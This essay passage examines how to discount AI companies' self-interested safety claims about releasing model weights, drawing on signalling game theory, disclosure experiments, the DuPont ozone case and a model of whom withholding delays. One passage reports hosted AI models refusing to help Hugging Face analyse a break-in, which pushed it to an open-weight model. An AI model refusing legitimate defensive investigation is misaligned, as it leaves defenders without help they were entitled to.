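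Interested parties can choose which true reasons to mention. Suppose ten equally weighty facts bear on a release decision, five for and five against. A company could publish only the five that suit it, and a reader who checked every one and found no mistakes would still end up with a lopsided view. So the reader has to look for missing reasons as well as check the stated ones. The quickest way to find them is often to read what the company's rivals say.

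Many arguments also depend partly on testimony. Anthropic's reason for limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview was easy to follow, since a model that is very good at hacking could help criminals. But most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that the model was that good. An analyst can go through such an argument premise by premise and discount only those that rest on the company's word.

### What an interested speaker can convey

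In their 1982 article "Strategic Information Transmission", Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer always wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because they would burden its rivals.

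If the regulator believed exact numbers, the developer would add 10 to each. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the developer would start adding 20, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from the numbers. A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the developer says only "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A developer whose model scores exactly 30 wants restrictions of 40, which is equally far from both responses. A developer with a lower score prefers the response to "low", and one with a higher score prefers the response to "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

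The developer could convey up to five grades of danger with a bias of 2 points, but nothing with a bias of 25 or more. "Low" covers a much narrower range than "high" in this example, so a statement against the speaker's bias gives the listener more information.

This reasoning fits AI only roughly. It requires the regulator to know the size of the developer's bias, and Cain notes in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that Crawford and Sobel did not examine what happens when the regulator doesn't. Nobody else knows how much Anthropic's revenue sways Amodei, and he may not know either. Developers are also unsure how dangerous their own models are. Their statements aren't always cheap talk, because a company can get into legal trouble for lying when it testifies to Congress or sells shares to the public.

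Paul Milgrom's 1981 article "Good News and Bad News" deals with speakers who can keep quiet but can't lie, because listeners can verify whatever they reveal. If several developers have each tested how easily criminals could misuse their open models, the one with the safest result publishes it. Listeners then think worse of everyone who stayed silent, so the developer with the next safest result gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result has no reason to publish, so a sceptical listener can treat silence as an admission of a bad result.

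A developer's silence about a safety test suggests a bad result only if listeners know that the developer ran the test and publishing the result has few drawbacks. An AI company may be silent because it never ran the test, or because the details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. For instance, it would be unfair to assume the worst because Meta did not mention testing Muse Spark Open against malicious retraining, but a regulator could ask whether it had, and silence after a direct question would be much stronger evidence of a problem.

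Milgrom and John Roberts showed in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986) that a listener who isn't sophisticated enough to be sceptical in the right way can still reach the right decision if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. For every wrong decision, some speaker must prefer the right one and be able to prove the relevant facts.

The dispute of July 2026 looks promising in this respect, since Nvidia gains from open models and Anthropic from closed ones. But the two camps' interests coincide on some questions. If both kinds of model needed much stricter limits, neither camp would profit from proving it. On other questions, such as whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, nobody has verifiable proof.

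### A worked example

An analyst can express the discount as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a developer is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before the developer made it by this ratio gives the odds afterward. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates. The analyst initially believes there is a 50% chance that releasing a certain model's weights would be dangerous.

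| What the analyst hears | Probability if release is dangerous | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed seller calls release dangerous | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The closed seller doesn't | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| An open-weight developer calls release dangerous | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| The open-weight developer doesn't | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 42% |

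A closed seller would probably warn of a danger whether or not it was real, so its warning is weak evidence. An open-weight developer seldom gives such a warning even when it is true, and almost never when it is false, so its warning is much stronger evidence. If the closed seller doesn't warn, the analyst has good reason to be less concerned, but an open-weight developer's silence offers little reassurance because it is expected in either case.

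The closed seller's warning still raises the analyst's belief. Even if closed sellers gave the same warning whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1 and the belief would stay at 50%. "They would say that" is therefore a reason to ignore a warning, but critics who accuse developers of fearmongering often wrongly treat it as evidence that the warning is false.

A second closed seller giving the same warning adds less evidence than the first, because both make money in the same way, read the same research and hire from the same pool. Suppose that once the first has warned, the second does so with probability 0.95 if release is dangerous and 0.85 if it isn't. The second warning then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.12, and the belief that release is dangerous rises from 60% to 63%. If the two had reached their views independently, their ratios would multiply to 2.25 and the belief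 would rise to 69%. Two independent witnesses with no stake, each giving the warning with probability 0.8 when it was true and 0.2 when it was false, would together raise the belief from 50% to 94%.

The result for the open-weight developer depends heavily on the 0.03, which is hard to estimate. If the true figure were 0.1, the ratio would be 3 and the belief would be 75%. A company may also have an interest that outsiders haven't noticed yet. Meta was known for open models when Mark Zuckerberg warned about future models in July 2025, so his warning looked like a statement against interest, but Meta's next flagship model was closed.

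### How people discount in practice

Experiments suggest that people sometimes discount claims from interested sources too much and sometimes too little. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) summarises a study in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 physicians reports of trials of three imaginary drugs. The researchers varied each trial's rigour and whether its report listed a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder.

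The physicians could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they were less willing to believe and act on company-funded trials, even large and well-designed ones. This concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. Some discount seems reasonable, though, since companies can leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and a reader who sees one excellent trial doesn't know how many others there were.

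Other doctors have hardly discounted at all. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists one of four versions of a report on a made-up drug for psychosis. The 393 whose answers were analyzed rated its credibility on a ten-point scale, averaging 4.64 when the report disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The same psychiatrists agreed strongly that drug companies can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect either.

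The psychiatrists rated bad news about the drug 0.81 points more credible than good news, and the gap was about the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. They therefore gave companies little or no extra credit for reporting bad news about their own drugs, though a statement against interest deserves it.

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with 147 students and jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). "Estimators" saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. "Advisers" had examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The jars contained $18.16 on average. The results below come from Cain's dissertation.

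| Advisers' interest | Average suggestion | Average estimate | Estimators' average error | Estimators' pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the estimators' | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| In conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| In conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

When estimators knew about the conflict, advisers exaggerated by about $4 more. Estimators moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, and their guesses varied more. The difference in pay was borderline statistically significant. Advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt less guilty once they had warned the estimators.

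The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to bring their estimates closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem. For houses that had sold for $175,000 to $200,000, advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they disclosed it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

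Developers' conflicts of interest are mostly public, since everyone knows what Anthropic and Nvidia sell. On this evidence, knowing about a conflict is not enough to make people discount a developer's argument correctly. Some may even trust a company more when it admits its interest, as Amodei did in replying to the open-weights letter, because they take the admission as a sign of honesty.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that hearing from an adviser without a conflict of interest helped only under nearly ideal conditions. People had to hear both pieces of advice at the same time, know which adviser had the conflict, and be able to see that the conflicted advice was biased. A legislative hearing could meet those conditions by putting an executive and an independent scientist on the same panel.

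Disclosing an interest can also make people more likely to follow an adviser they meet in person. In a different experiment, advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they stood to gain from it. Of the people who received this advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they didn't want to seem to be accusing the adviser of corruption. They were less likely to follow the advice if they could decide in private or after a delay, so officials have good reason not to commit themselves while an executive is in the room.

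### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can profit from a rule and still be right that the danger is real. In the 1970s, DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

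DuPont spent the next decade resisting regulation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. But DuPont also said the science was too uncertain and that 200,000 American jobs depended on the industry. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans anyway. That left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than ten years.

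DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but they were more expensive, and customers wouldn't switch while CFCs were available. The company stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new scientific estimates made the danger look smaller. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

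By then DuPont's interests had changed too. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few other companies had the skills to make them. Only government action could create a market for something so expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance behind the Montreal Protocol, which followed in 1987, as "the green and the greedy", and conclude that DuPont's economic interests helped to shape the treaty.

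DuPont still denied that the science justified immediate cuts. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and less than a week later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but DuPont had turned towards substitutes two years earlier.

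In 1990, when environmental groups wanted to ban many of the HCFCs, a family of CFC substitutes that DuPont planned to sell, the company warned Congress not to assume that other technologies were ready. A year later, it urged the government to phase out CFCs sooner. Both positions suited DuPont's business, but they also had some merit, since one of the HCFCs it defended did less than 2% as much damage to ozone as a common CFC.

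DuPont eventually made more money from the substitutes than it had from CFCs, according to CNN Money's *The ozone lesson* (2007). The danger was also real. Countries have since phased out more than 99% of the controlled chemicals, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980s condition by mid-century. Weather made the hole larger again in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reports that the long-term recovery is still on track.

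In 1986, an analyst who didn't know about the substitutes could have mistaken DuPont's request for limits on its own product for strong testimony against interest. An analyst who did know could have wrongly dismissed the danger as a sales pitch. Measurements by scientists who sold neither product were a much better guide to the danger than either reading of DuPont's motives. A single case can't show how often self-serving warnings turn out to be true, and Microsoft's broad claim in 2002 that disclosure would endanger national security did not hold up.

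### A procedure for both sides

These results suggest five steps for judging a safety claim by an interested company. Most of them help estimate how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were false.

1. State what the company gains if people believe the claim, including from products it hasn't launched yet.
2. Check whether the company's leaders held the view before they had the interest. An old view is less likely to be an excuse, although people also choose businesses that fit their beliefs.
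3. Look for costs the company has accepted because of the claim, and for people on either side who have said something against their own interest.
4. Seek evidence from people who gain nothing either way, preferably before reading the company's own case, because first impressions are hard to undo.
5. Ask whether a rule that serves the company less would deal with the same risk, and whether the company would support it.

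The table applies these steps to the best-known claim on each side of the argument about open weights.

| Step | "Released weights cannot be withdrawn" | "Open models favour defenders" |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains if people believe it | Companies that sell access to closed models | Open-weight developers, and sellers of chips, hosting and products that use models |
| Whether the view came first | Partly. OpenAI's founders discussed the risks of publishing in 2016, before they had a product. | Partly. Programmers said much the same about open source code in the 1990s. |
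| Costs and admissions | The signatories of the open-weights letter accept it, against their interest | Most signatories gave up nothing by saying it |
| Disinterested evidence | Copies of Meta's first LLaMA model stayed in circulation after the leak of 2023 | Very little beyond single incidents |
| A less self-serving rule | The same tests for open and closed models, and strict security for closed weights, which thieves could also copy for good | Early access for defenders, without immediate public release |

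The claim about withdrawal needs no discount, because both sides accept it and anyone can check it. But it doesn't show that a developer should keep a particular model closed. That depends on how much harm people would do with the weights, and closed sellers' claims about that harm do need a discount. The claim about defenders is a forecast, so it depends more on the speaker's judgement and should get a larger discount.

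The best-known evidence for the second claim is the break-in at Hugging Face, which switched to an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to analyse the attack. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that running the model on the company's own computers also kept sensitive data in-house. But nobody has compared similar investigations with and without open models. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready as a backup. A provider could also give known investigators emergency access, which would meet much of the same need without publishing weights.

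### Whom withholding delays

Both claims can be true of the same AI model. Commey shows this with a mathematical model of three groups that might want the AI's capabilities. Sophisticated attackers, such as a foreign intelligence agency, can steal the weights, distil the hosted version or use a foreign rival. Opportunists depend on easy public access. Defenders work in many separate organisations, often with little money.

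If the developer withholds the weights, each group has to wait until it finds an adequate substitute. The chance that a member of a group is still waiting after t years is:

chance of still waiting = e^(−r × t)

Here r is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, the chance that a group has not yet found a substitute after one year is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. For opportunists, who have few other routes, it may be close to 100%.

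Withholding would therefore delay defenders somewhat more than the most capable attackers, which supports the signatories, but it would also hold back nearly all the opportunists, as Amodei argues. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances after a year would be 82% and 22%, and withholding would mainly delay attackers. The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. If it were much more useful for attack than for defence, release could be a mistake even when defenders gain access sooner.

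Commey then compares four policies by their total benefits and harms, with a separate penalty because nobody can recall released weights. Under the starting assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. Immediate release with safeguards comes a close second, followed by permanent hosted access and then release with few safeguards.

Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the policies came out best this often:

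| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Permanent hosted access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent hosted access varied from 7.7% to 32.3%, depending on how wide a range of assumptions Commey allowed, so an advocate on either side could choose a range that suited them.

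Giving defenders a head start is less self-serving for both camps, because the closed seller eventually loses its exclusive product and the open-weight developer has to wait. Whether it works depends on how quickly defenders use the time. At the starting rates, a defender with a one-year head start has about a 70% chance of putting protection in place before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, the chance can drop to 11%, and a longer head start would barely raise it.

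Commey also points out that profit can distort the choice in both directions, since hosted access protects revenue even if it doesn't slow attackers, and the harm falls on strangers when people misuse released weights.

No one has yet measured how long withholding a model delays attackers or how often open models help defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that withholding a model delays attackers less than it used to, but it doesn't show how soon a particular attacker could use an open model instead. A regulator could reasonably ask a closed seller which attackers it expects to delay and for how long, and ask an open-weight developer which defenders have used its earlier models to fix something.

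### Whether fear of capture is a good objection

Some critics accept that AI may be dangerous but oppose safety rules because companies would turn them to their own advantage. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in a 2025 article in *AI & Society* that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful companies. He describes the harms and injustices that could follow and finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

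If Metcalf is right, a badly written safety law could raise prices and reduce choice while adding little safety. That is a good reason to examine who would bear the law's costs and who would write the tests, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the models are. An opponent who relies on this argument still has to show that a captured law would be worse than no law, which depends on the size of the danger.

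Companies can also influence governments not to regulate, which is closer to what most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Press reports are an imperfect record of influence, but these give no reason to think that leaving AI unregulated is the neutral choice.

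Fear of capture is therefore a better objection to particular provisions than to safety rules in general. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research and better access for civil society, so that officials depend less on what companies tell them. Legislators can also reduce what a company gains from a rule, as Congress did with CFCs when it kept the limits on production but taxed some of the extra profit that scarcity would have brought to DuPont and other producers. An AI law might require strict tests but make the largest developers pay for testing their smaller rivals' models. A company that still supported such a law would be easier to believe.
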